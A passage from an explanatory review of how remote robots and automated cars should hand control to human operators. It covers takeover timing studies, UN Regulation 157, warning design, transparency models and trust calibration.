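Heavy traffic added almost a second to the time drivers needed to take over, while the phone conversation added less than 0.2 seconds. The phone result may not apply to a robot operator talking on the radio, because a driver on the phone can still watch the road. An operator who is describing an earlier camera image to a rescue team may not be looking at the live video.

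Designers should not rely on average takeover times, because a few people take much longer than the rest. In one study, drivers took a median of 3.5 seconds, but individual times ranged from 1.4 to 6.7 seconds. A 3.5-second warning would have been too short for half of them.

### How large the time budget should be

Many driving studies give drivers 7 seconds of warning before they must take over, although two of the papers in the review suggest that this is too short for many drivers. Researchers' recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds.

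People also take over more slowly when they have more warning. In one experiment, drivers given 5 seconds of warning took over in 2.10 seconds on average, while those given 7 seconds took 2.89. A measured takeover time therefore depends partly on how much warning the experiment gave.

Liang and colleagues suggest predicting how long the driver will need to take over, then adding a buffer for steadying the car and completing the manoeuvre. From ten studies, they calculated an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6 seconds, so most of the recommended time comes after the driver's first input. But in eight of the studies, the recommended time was at least as long as the longest time tested, so those studies could not show whether even more time would have helped.

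Longer warnings eventually stop helping. One study compared warning times from 3 to 60 seconds and found 10 seconds acceptable for both safety and efficiency. If a request comes very early, drivers may see no reason for it and treat it as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore expect outcomes to improve as warning time increases and then slowly get worse. They inferred this from the general pattern of the research and call for experiments to measure the curve. Drivers' preferences may also differ from what safety requires, since older drivers in another study preferred 45 seconds to 15.

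Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *Your Interface, Your Control*, tested warning times of 4, 8 and 12 seconds with 37 people in a driving simulator. Each person took over 12 times, on town and country roads, after doing a visual task. A countdown showed the time left. There was no hazard ahead, and the car stopped driving itself only when the countdown ended, so some people waited until the last moment.

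The time budget affected people's workload ratings (p = 0.023), but it made no significant difference to their brain activity or to where they looked. On country roads, drivers who had just taken over directed about 4% of their glances at the mirrors, compared with 8% when they drove by hand throughout. The pattern was similar in town. Drivers who had just taken over looked at road signs more, so they were not simply inattentive, but they may have known less about what was behind them. A robot operator needs that information to reverse out of rubble. Extra seconds help only if the operator uses them to look around, which a countdown does not ensure.

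### Where the request appears

In a second experiment, Gomaa and colleagues compared takeover requests shown on a *head-up display*, in the driver's line of sight to the road, with requests shown on a *head-down display*, a tablet 30 centimetres to the right of the steering wheel. The 29 participants were searching for shapes or typing city names on another tablet, and had 7 seconds to respond before a collision.

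| Result | Head-up | Head-down |
|---|---|---|
| Requests missed, out of 116 | 3 | 15 |
| Average response time when people responded | 2.59 s | 2.78 s |
| Average response time, counting each miss as 7 s | 2.71 s | 3.32 s |

The main benefit of the head-up display was fewer misses, in which drivers did not respond. Drivers who did respond were only 0.19 seconds faster with the display, and they followed a path closer to the ideal one. Fourteen of the 18 misses came from a group of 15 people who spent less time looking at the road and more time looking at their other task.

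The head-up display significantly improved response times on the slower town roads, which the team classed as less complex, but had no clear advantage on fast country roads. The paper nevertheless recommends head-down displays for hazards in less complex surroundings, which is hard to reconcile with these results. The p-values are also approximate, because the tests treated all 232 takeovers as independent even though each person contributed eight.

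A message over the video is a robot control station's equivalent of a head-up display. More operators should notice it than would notice a message on a side panel, though those looking away from the screen would still miss it.

### Warning in two stages

A *two-stage warning* gives an early notice that a takeover may be coming, followed by a request to take control. Between the two, the operator can finish a sentence on the radio, look at the video and reach for the joystick. If the robot frees itself, no request follows and the operator has lost only a few seconds, so more false alarms are acceptable for early notices than for requests. The amber band on a health bar could serve as the early notice.

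Experimenters have not established how far in advance an operator should be warned. In an exploratory study, *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested the smell of peppermint as an early notice. In each run, the 18 participants sat through 20 minutes of monotonous automated driving before a beep told them to take over because a stationary vehicle was blocking the lane. Depending on the run, an experimenter released the scent 3 seconds before the beep, at the beep, or not at all.

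| Result | Beep only | Scent at the beep | Scent 3 s earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with data | 12 | 13 | 8 |
| Average takeover time | 3.78 s | 3.18 s | 2.12 s |
| Runs with a collision | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Average of the largest distance from the lane centre | 0.57 m | 1.58 m | 1.73 m |
| Runs in which people recalled the scent | 0 | 8 | 2 |

Drivers seem to have responded fastest with the early scent, but the experiment cannot show that the scent was the reason. Technical faults eliminated 21 of the 54 planned runs, and only six of the early-scent runs produced a takeover time. Each arrangement also used a different driving scenario. Wang and colleagues present the results as ideas for further research and do not recommend an interval.

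The scent was also too slow to test a two-stage warning properly. In a pilot, people noticed it about 3 seconds after its release. Drivers would therefore have noticed scent released 3 seconds before the beep at about the same time as the beep itself. If the scent was released with the beep, they would have noticed it when the average driver was already steering or braking. Remote robots have a similar problem on a smaller scale, because a cue takes time to reach the operator, who can't start reacting until it arrives.

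### Keeping the operator ready

An operator who already knows what the robot is doing should need less warning. Vibrations are one way to keep the operator informed. Pandey used them to inform people about the road while they played a game, and the participants did not find them disruptive. Pandey also cites an experiment in which the accelerator pedal continuously signalled the distance to the car in front. Drivers finished tasks such as choosing a CD track sooner in the more critical situations, without following the car in front more closely. Pandey measured what people knew about the road but not how well they took over, so it is still unclear whether such cues shorten a takeover.

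A robot can also keep people involved by asking them questions. In *I Need Your Help... or Do I?*, Roy, Smith and colleagues (2023) tested a robot that asks for help it does not think it needs, a behavior they call *performative autonomy*. In their first experiment, 264 people recruited online watched a robot move cargo around a simulated space station while they did a memory task. Every 80 seconds, the robot found a storage berth blocked. It silently solved the problem for some people, asked others to approve its solution, and asked the rest to choose one.

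Every 100 seconds, the screen went blank and people were asked which of three berths was blocked. Those with the silent robot were right 44% of the time, compared with 60% for those who approved solutions and 62% for those who chose them. Guessing would be right 33% of the time, so people with the silent robot seem to have known the answer only about 16% of the time, and those who chose solutions about 43%. The questions did not increase the workload people reported.

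This is a large effect, but the robot's questions and the test were both about a blocked berth. The questions may have drawn attention to that one fact without improving awareness of anything else. Roy and colleagues also did not include a robot that simply told people about the blockage, so the benefit may not depend on asking a question.

In the second experiment, with 318 people, the robot misjudged where to put the cargo in at least three of five tasks, which changed the results considerably.

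| Correct answers about the blocked berth | Silent robot | Approve a solution | Choose a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot always right | 44% | 60% | 62% |
| Robot often wrong, easy memory task | 59% | 34% | 53% |
| Robot often wrong, hard memory task | 38% | 38% | 57% |

When the robot was often wrong, asking people to choose a solution helped only those with the hardest memory task. Asking them to approve one never clearly helped, and it did harm with the easiest memory task. People who chose a solution gave the robot the right instruction 78% of the time and took 8.7 seconds on average, compared with 54% and 15.9 seconds for those who approved or rejected one. The slower group had to find the best answer, compare it with the robot's and, if they disagreed, answer a second question. A request for consent to a mode switch is also a yes-or-no question, so it may take longer to answer than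 expected.

One question every 80 seconds is 45 an hour, which would be a heavy burden for an operator who also uses the radio. The experiments lasted only eight minutes and did not measure whether people stop taking the questions seriously once they learn that the robot doesn't need the answers.

### What the UN rules require

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out what a car must do when the driver needs to take back control. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 kilometres per hour, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. It first took effect in 2021, and the UN Treaty Collection's *United Nations Regulation No. 157* lists 57 parties to it. The timings below come from the version that took effect in January 2023, which calls a takeover request a *transition demand*.

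| Time since the demand began | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Asks the driver to take over, suspends films and other activities on its screens, and keeps driving |
| No later than 4 s | Makes the demand stronger |
| No earlier than 10 s | Begins to stop if the driver has not taken over, with its hazard lights on |
| Once it has stopped | Switches the system off and does not move again until the driver acts |

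If the car or its automation fails severely, the car may begin to stop at once. It should normally brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared and should stop in the safest place it can reach.

The 10 seconds are therefore the minimum time the car must normally wait before it begins to stop, not a warning time that suits every situation. For an event the car knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must make the demand early enough to stop before the exit if nobody responds. A car that held 130 kilometres per hour for 10 seconds and then braked at the normal limit would need about 19 seconds and 520 metres to stop. For an unexpected event, such as roadworks, the car must make the demand as soon as it detects the problem, and it must brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent.

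The rules also require the system to check that the driver is ready, by looking for signs such as blinking, head movements and use of the controls. If it cannot find at least two such signs in the last 30 seconds, it must warn the driver, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it must make a transition demand. After a demand, holding the wheel switches the automation off only if the system also detects that the driver is paying attention, for example by looking at the road. The driver can still override the automation without this check by actively steering, braking or accelerating.

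A robot's control station could use a webcam to make similar checks, so that the robot doesn't rely on a handover when nobody is at the controls.

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted a broader regulation that includes fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reports that it relies more on a manufacturer's safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that the system is safe, than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The new regulation, Regulation 185, does not simply replace Regulation 157, which the Council of the EU listed among the existing rules that the forum might amend at the same meeting.

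Draft guidance from April 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), covers vehicles that receive instructions from people such as traffic police. It would allow some vehicles to hand control to a person on board and manufacturers to use remote intervention.

### A timeline for a remote robot

Suppose the search robot is moving at 1 metre per second, the Husky's top speed, when it detects an open stairwell 6 metres ahead. The network delays every signal by half a second in each direction. The robot can brake at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs half a metre to stop.

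The table compares two operators. The quick one takes 2.7 seconds, the average for drivers in the analysis of 520 cases. The slow one takes 8.7 seconds, the average time people took to choose a solution for Roy and colleagues' robot. Nothing forced those people to hurry, so they may have taken longer than an operator would in an emergency. However, someone looking through a camera probably needs more time than a driver.

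| Event, if the robot keeps moving | Quick operator | Slow operator |
|---|---|---|
| Robot sends the request | 0 s, 6 m from the edge | 0 s, 6 m from the edge |
| Request reaches the operator | 0.5 s, 5.5 m | 0.5 s, 5.5 m |
| Operator moves the joystick | 3.2 s, 2.8 m | 9.2 s, after the robot has fallen |
| Command reaches the robot | 3.7 s, 2.3 m | 9.7 s |
| Operator sees the robot respond | 4.2 s | – |

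The quick operator can stop the robot 1.8 metres from the edge, but has only one chance to give the right command. If the first command turns the robot the wrong way, the operator does not see the mistake until 4.2 seconds. A correction sent one second later would reach the robot at 5.7 seconds, when it could be 0.3 metres from the edge and unable to stop in time. The delayed video adds to the difficulty because, at full speed, it shows the stairwell half a metre further away than it is.

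The notice the robot should give can be written as a sum:

Notice = 2 × one-way delay + takeover time + buffer

With the slow operator and the 6-second buffer from the driving studies, this comes to 15.7 seconds, or nearly 16 metres at full speed. A one-way delay of 2 seconds would raise it to 18.7 seconds. A robot in a collapsed building often can't see that far ahead.

### When a safe stop is better

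If the robot brakes as soon as it detects the stairwell, it stops after one second, 5.5 metres from the edge, before even the quick operator would have touched the joystick. Both operators can then take as long as they need to look around, and the network delay no longer puts the robot at risk. Stopping is therefore better than a handover on the move whenever the robot can stop safely and the time available is shorter than the notice in the formula. As in the earlier stairwell example, the software should stop the robot without waiting for permission.

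When a problem is less certain, the robot can slow down instead of stopping. At 0.25 metres per second, it would take about 23 seconds to reach the edge, which is enough time for the slow operator with the full buffer. It could slow down when it gives the early notice of a two-stage warning, then stop if the danger becomes clear. Cars have less freedom to slow down in traffic, although Regulation 157 lets them do so during a transition demand.

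Stopping also makes false alarms less disruptive for the robot. The detector in the earlier example raised 5.7 false alarms an hour. If the slow operator needed about 10 seconds to clear each one, the robot would lose roughly a minute an hour. The alarms could disrupt the operator much more, because each one would interrupt a radio call or a search for victims.

Handing over control while the robot is moving makes more sense when the change can be predicted well in advance. If the robot's map ends at a doorway 30 metres away, it can immediately ask the operator to take over and keep driving. It should plan to stop before the doorway if the operator hasn't taken over by then.

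Stopping can also be the wrong choice, because a stopped robot might block a rescue team's only way out or sit in radiation that is damaging its electronics. In these cases it needs somewhere safer to go, such as a side room or the last place it passed safely, just as Regulation 157 has cars seek the safest place they can reach. A long warning matters most when the robot cannot get there by itself, because it has to request help while it is still moving.

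The network delay also creates a risk after a stop, because an operator who has not yet seen the robot stop may push the joystick to steer round the stairwell. The command will arrive when the robot is already standing still and could set it moving towards the edge, so the robot should ignore it. The robot could require the operator to let the joystick return to the centre and push it again once the screen shows that the robot has stopped.

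## How much to explain, and whether trust then fits the robot

An operator can safely read a long explanation when the robot has stopped short of a stairwell, but while it is still moving, every line of text takes up some of the time left to respond. An explanation is worth that time only if it helps the operator decide whether they or the robot should drive. Most experiments on this have tested advice about plans, but a few let people change a robot's level of autonomy while it displayed its confidence.

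### The transparency model

Several of these experiments use a model that Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) set out in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report. The model applies the three parts of situation awareness to the software doing the work. At level 1, the display shows the software's current state, its goals and what it proposes to do. Level 2 adds the reasoning behind the proposal and the constraints the software took into account. Level 3 adds the expected outcome, including the chance of success and how uncertain the prediction is.

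In this example, the search robot is slipping on rubble and needs its operator to take over. The table shows the robot's message being built up one step at a time. The reading times are based on four words a second, a typical speed for plain text.

| Level | Text added to the message | Total words | Total reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Driving to doorway. Please take control. | 6 | 1.5 s |
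| 2 | Tracks slipping on loose rubble for 5 seconds. No clear route around it. | 19 | 4.8 s |
| 3, outcome | Likely to get stuck within a minute if autonomous driving continues. | 30 | 7.5 s |
| 3, uncertainty | Estimate uncertain: little data on this surface. | 37 | 9.3 s |

An operator who sees only the first line knows what to do but not what is wrong, and might push the joystick forward and dig the tracks in deeper. The second line suggests reversing. The third shows there is a minute left, enough to finish a sentence on the radio, and the last is a reason to check the video before relying on that minute.

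The full message takes six times as long to read as the first line. In the earlier stairwell example, the operator had 6 seconds in total, so the robot would go over the edge before the operator finished reading. Chen and colleagues do not think every message needs all three levels. Someone in a hurry may need only the proposed action and the expected outcome, which here would take 4.3 seconds.

They also expected longer explanations to increase workload. To limit this, they suggest that the software should work some things out for the operator, and that designers should combine information in graphics. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact on Key Human-Autonomy Teaming Variables* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, describes an experiment in which Selkowitz and colleagues used such graphics. One to three red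 blocks showed how much of its resources a robot was likely to use, and a half-transparent block showed that it might use more. Similar blocks could show the search robot's risk of getting stuck, and an operator could probably read them faster than the last two lines of the table.

Naming the robot's current step at level 1 can reveal a problem, as with the label "DRIVING TO DOORWAY". *Being Transparent about Transparency* (Lyons, 2013) gives the example of a search robot hovering over one spot, which is normal while it checks a victim for signs of life but not while it is returning to base. Lyons also wants robots to show their current level of autonomy. A later version of the Army model, in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), adds information flowing from the operator to the software.

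### Whether explanations improve decisions

Bhaskara found five studies that varied how much the software explained. The most informative is *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016). Participants directed a group of unmanned vehicles on several missions. For each mission, the software recommended one plan and offered an alternative, and sometimes it recommended the wrong one. The table shows how often participants chose correctly. The figures for the plan alone are calculated from the improvements that Bhaskara reports.

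| What the display showed | Accepted correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasoning | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Showing the reasoning significantly improved both kinds of decision. Adding the uncertainty mainly helped people reject wrong advice, perhaps because it showed them what to check. One message, for example, warned that the effect of fog on speed was uncertain. Response time and workload did not differ significantly between the displays, even though some had more to read. But Bhaskara gives no sample sizes, and notes that nobody had tested whether the benefits would hold under time pressure or a heavier workload.

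Whether an operator should review the software's advice at all depends partly on how often the software is right. Someone who always accepts the advice will be right as often as the software is. If the rates in the table held at every level of software accuracy, people who saw only the plan would do better than this only when the software was right less than about 70% of the time. That threshold would rise to 84% for people who also saw the reasoning, and to 88% for those who saw the uncertainty as well. For a robot whose proposed mode changes are right 95% of the time, even well-informed operators would make more mistakes by judging each proposal than by accepting them all. Judging could still be worthwhile if wrongly accepting a change does much more harm than wrongly rejecting one.

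### Mixed results for the fullest displays

Stowers and colleagues tested a similar interface in *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016). All their displays included the agent's reasoning, some added expected outcomes, and the fullest also showed uncertainty. According to Bhaskara, people accepted correct advice most often with the fullest display but rated it the least usable. Stowers and colleagues did not report whether these differences were significant. If they are real, people can find a display less usable even when it helps them, so a designer who relied on usability ratings might remove uncertainty information that was helping.

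In an experiment by Wright and colleagues, adding a detail to an explanation seemed to make it less useful. Participants guided a convoy through a simulated city while software recommended changes of route. When the software gave a reason, such as dense fog, people accepted wrong advice less often. When it also gave the time of the fog report, this benefit disappeared. Wright and colleagues thought the time had created ambiguity. That seems more likely than Bhaskara's suggestion that too much information can make operators complacent, because the addition was only a few words long. An operator who learns that a fog report is an hour old still doesn't know whether the fog has cleared. Similarly, "tracks still slipping" would be more useful to the search robot's operator than "slip detected 40 seconds ago".

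Of the five teams, only Selkowitz and colleagues measured situation awareness. Their participants watched a simulated robot that travelled with a squad of soldiers, and answered questions when the simulation paused. When the display showed expected outcomes as well as the reasoning, participants were better at understanding the robot's behaviour and predicting what would happen. When it also showed uncertainty, their scores did not differ significantly from those with any other display. Bhaskara takes this as a sign that people can receive too much information, but the evidence is weak because the fullest display was not significantly worse than the one that left out only uncertainty.

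Another study by Wright and colleagues, in which people planned routes for a team of soldiers, gives better evidence that extra information can have drawbacks. In one of its two experiments, people spent longer at each checkpoint when the display included more than basic information. They also used more fuel when the display showed predictions as well as reasoning.

Two summaries of related work are more positive. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) concludes that more transparency need not increase workload, although adding information about uncertainty did not increase trust further. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016) reports that people calibrated their trust better as transparency increased. Both come from the research programme behind several of the studies above, so neither is strong independent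 support.

### From advice on plans to changes of control

Most of these participants were judging advice about a plan or a route. An operator who accepts a change of control may then have to drive, which requires knowing such things as where the nearest obstacle is and which way the wheels are pointing. An explanation of why one plan is better than another doesn't include that information. The operator may also have to act while the robot is still moving, whereas a decision about a plan can usually wait.

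The 2025 experiment with a simulated office robot is closer to the search robot's situation. Transparency in that experiment helped mainly when the robot started the mode changes, which suggests saving longer explanations for changes the operator did not choose.

Ruan and colleagues also let operators switch modes, but their scores described the surroundings and did not explain why a switch was needed. The scores increased people's trust in their own understanding but did not significantly change their trust in the robot (p = 0.080). Researchers who ask only one question about "trust" could easily confuse the two.

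### Why more trust is not always better

Chen and colleagues write that "it is not expected that trust will increase with transparency". If a display reveals that a robot is unreliable, the operator should trust the robot less. The goal is to calibrate trust to the robot's reliability, and the next table shows what that means for an operator who can take over.

| | Operator lets the robot drive | Operator takes over |
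|---|---|---|
| Robot can handle the situation | Correct. A good cue makes this more common. | Unnecessary takeover. A good cue makes this rarer. |
| Robot cannot handle the situation | Dangerous reliance. A good cue makes this rarer. | Correct. A good cue makes this more common. |

Researchers call the two errors *disuse* (an unnecessary takeover) and *misuse* (dangerous reliance). A cue that simply makes people trust the robot more will reduce disuse but increase misuse.

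Suppose a mission has 100 stretches of driving, and the robot can handle 80 of them. With a plain display, the operator lets the robot drive on 60% of stretches, whether or not it can handle them. A reassuring display, such as an icon that is always green, raises this to 90%. With an informative display, the operator lets the robot drive on 90% of the stretches it can handle and 20% of those it cannot.

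| Stretches of driving | Plain display | Reassuring display | Informative display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot able, robot drives | 48 | 72 | 72 |
| Robot able, operator takes over | 32 | 8 | 8 |
| Robot unable, robot drives | 12 | 18 | 4 |
| Robot unable, operator takes over | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Correct choices | 56 | 74 | 88 |

The reassuring display leads to more correct choices than the plain one, because the robot can usually cope, but also to six more cases of dangerous reliance. If each case of dangerous reliance means spending ten minutes freeing a stuck robot, and each unnecessary takeover wastes one minute, the errors take up 152 minutes with the plain display, 188 with the reassuring one and 48 with the informative one. The reassuring display might still score highest on a trust questionnaire, since people rely on the robot most when they have it.

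In Mercado and colleagues' study, people accepted correct advice more often with the fullest display than with the plan alone (89% compared with 76%) and wrong advice less often (19% compared with 45%). They also reported more trust in the software's recommendations, which designers should welcome only because people's decisions improved too.

The four cells leave out the operator who is right to override the software but then makes the wrong adjustment, a case Chen and colleagues include in their own version of the table. On the rubble, this operator would take over a slipping robot and drive it into a hole. That would count as a success in a tally of takeovers, which is another reason to measure takeover quality.

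Trust can even rise because operators know less. The summary of a US research project on trust in robots, published on the grants database Grantome, reports that reducing people's situation awareness increased their trust in a robot. People who see less of what a robot is doing may miss its mistakes or feel they have no choice but to depend on it.

### Robots that display their confidence

The same project produced some of the best evidence on how people use a robot whose reliability changes. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) gave people difficult driving tasks and made the robot's autonomy less reliable at different times. These drops in reliability affected people's trust and how often and when they switched modes. But trust was more strongly related to people's own actions than to the robot's performance, so an operator's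 trust score may partly reflect how well they think they drove.

The team then added a display of the robot's confidence, as reported in Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*. Yanco, a team member, gives details in the lecture slides *Designing Robots for Humans*. Twelve people drove the robot without the display and another 16 drove it with the display. They had to follow the correct path, avoid hitting objects, finish quickly and do secondary tasks, and their pay depended on how well they did.

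People with the confidence display divided control between themselves and the robot better, but they switched modes more often and had a higher workload. Their trust did not differ from that of people without the display. Desai and colleagues conclude that the display's effect on how people allocated control was independent of trust. Measuring only trust would have missed this effect.

The comparison has weaknesses. The people without the display were 37 years old on average, compared with 22 for those with it. Younger people may have more experience with video games, which could explain some of the difference in how the two groups divided control. The finding on trust is also uncertain. With groups of 12 and 16, a study needs a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations, which is large, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The project summary on Grantome also reports that feedback on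 the robot's status increased workload, but it lists improved trust as one of the project's discoveries.

### Trust that lags behind the robot

Desai and colleagues measured trust during the drive and afterwards. When reliability dropped early in a run, people lost trust at the time, but the final questionnaire did not show this loss. Trust also had *inertia*, meaning it was slow to change after the robot's performance changed.

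Inertia can lead an operator to trust the robot too little or too much. If the search robot fails in its first two minutes and then works well, an operator who keeps driving by hand until the fifth minute has wasted three minutes of good autonomy. If it works well for an hour and then begins to perform worse, the operator may leave it alone for too long. A single score at the end of the mission would reveal neither mistake. In *Robot confidence and trust alignment*, Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues describe the ideal as trust that matches the robot's performance throughout the interaction, and propose ways to measure this in real time.

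A short explanation after a failure may help trust recover. Lyons cites a study in which people used software to find targets in pictures of woodland. Their trust fell after the software made errors, but recovered faster when they knew why the errors occurred. The search robot could report that a reflective floor had interfered with its laser scanner and that it was now past that floor. Reporting only that the trouble is over would be misleading if the next room could have a similar floor, so the message should name the condition that caused the trouble.

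### When and how to show confidence

Yanco recommends giving operators feedback only when the robot is failing. This could reduce the extra workload, and it fits the finding that alerts are most useful for reminding operators to return to the robot. But Yanco compared people who had feedback with people who had none, so the study did not test this recommendation.

If the confidence gauge is hidden, the operator also can't tell whether the robot is doing well or the software that evaluates it has crashed. A small, steady light could show that the monitoring is still running. The mode label should stay visible because the operator needs it even when everything is going well.

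A robot can also report its confidence before it sets off, when reading the report takes no time away from driving. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment* (2022) tested this online with a simple grid navigation task in which people could switch between driving the robot themselves and letting it drive. When they saw the robot's self-assessment in advance, their trust matched its ability better and they did better at the task, but the trust they reported rose only slightly.

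The study judged people's trust partly by how they shared control with the robot, although people also switch modes out of simple preference.

A robot's self-assessment from the start of a task can become outdated as soon as the robot reaches loose rubble. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* addresses this with a robot that reassesses itself during the task. Updating only when something important changes would also give the operator fewer messages than updating continuously.

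It is less clear what form the feedback should take. Desai and colleagues gave eight people *semantic* feedback, in which the signal itself carries a meaning, and another eight *non-semantic* feedback, in which it doesn't. With groups that small, a difference would have to be about 1.5 standard deviations for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Agrawal and Yanco (2018) returned to the question in *Feedback Methods in HRI*, a two-page conference paper on how feedback methods affect real-time trust and workload. Until larger studies compare formats, designers have little basis for choosing one for its effect on trust. It is safer to choose the one that operators read correctly and quickly in a trial with a realistic second task.

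### Training as an alternative

Lyons names training and interface design as main ways to make a robot easier to understand, as do Alonso and de la Puente. Training suits facts that stay the same, such as what the health score measures or how the robot behaves when it loses its radio link. The display can then show mainly what is happening now.

An operator who has practised on rubble already knows that the robot should reverse when its tracks slip and that waiting makes things worse. For this person, "Slipping: take control" could replace the first two levels of the longer message. It takes less than a second to read, compared with almost five. But the operator cannot know from training that the tracks are slipping now, or how the robot will cope with a surface nobody has tried.

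*Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* suggests roughly how much practice people need. Twenty people trained for 20 to 25 minutes and had to complete a test course without a collision. They then drove a simulated Husky robot through the same search mission five times. For half of them, only the operator could switch modes, and for the other half, the software could too. An experienced member of the research team also did one run with each arrangement.

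| Average result | First run | Fifth run | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time, operator may switch | 290.8 s | 280.1 s | 273 s |
| Completion time, either may switch | 291.5 s | 281.6 s | 272 s |
| Mode switches, operator may switch | 4.7 | 3.0 | 4 |
| Mode switches, either may switch | 6.0 | 3.7 | 5 |

Both groups became significantly faster. By the fifth run, they had closed between half and three-fifths of the gap between their first time and the expert's. Their times had not levelled off after about 75 minutes, so even people who had passed a test were still learning.

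The results for switching are harder to interpret. When either side could switch, participants switched less often by the fifth run, which the research team takes as a possible sign that they had learned to rely on the software. The fall was significant only in a one-tailed test, which checks for change in one direction. The expert, who was faster, switched more often than the participants and let the robot drive 59% of the time, compared with their 77%. The participants may have come to rely on the robot more without getting better at judging when they should. One run by one expert isn't enough to confirm this, but it is a reason not to treat less switching as proof of better-calibrated trust.

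Some operators will never get much practice. The same paper cites an earlier study that gave people 20 minutes to get used to a search robot. The study describes this as too little but realistic, because operators would train once and then use the robot only occasionally. The display has to make up for what these operators have forgotten, ideally with a plain instruction.

A reading such as "slip 5 s, wheel speed normal" is short, but it helps only operators with enough experience to know what it implies. This may be why experienced participants in the Health Bar study wanted more detail before deciding. An interface could show everyone the instruction and let trained operators open the readings behind it.

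Training does not guarantee that people will understand a short label. Trained airline pilots, for example, looked at "VNAV ALT" and did nothing. Before replacing a sentence with a code, a designer should check that operators who see the code can say what the robot will do next, and check again some weeks after training.

Lyons warns against relying too much on brief studies with novices, since people who understand a robot well may use it quite differently. Most of the display experiments have this limitation, and the benefits they found might shrink once people had learned the same facts in training. The learning study can't show whether training or fuller messages work better, because everyone received the same training and the same screen. An experiment could give half its participants extra practice and half of each group fuller messages, then count unnecessary takeovers and cases of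 dangerous reliance. This would show whether an hour of training prevents more of these errors than an extra line of text, and whether trained operators still benefit from that line.
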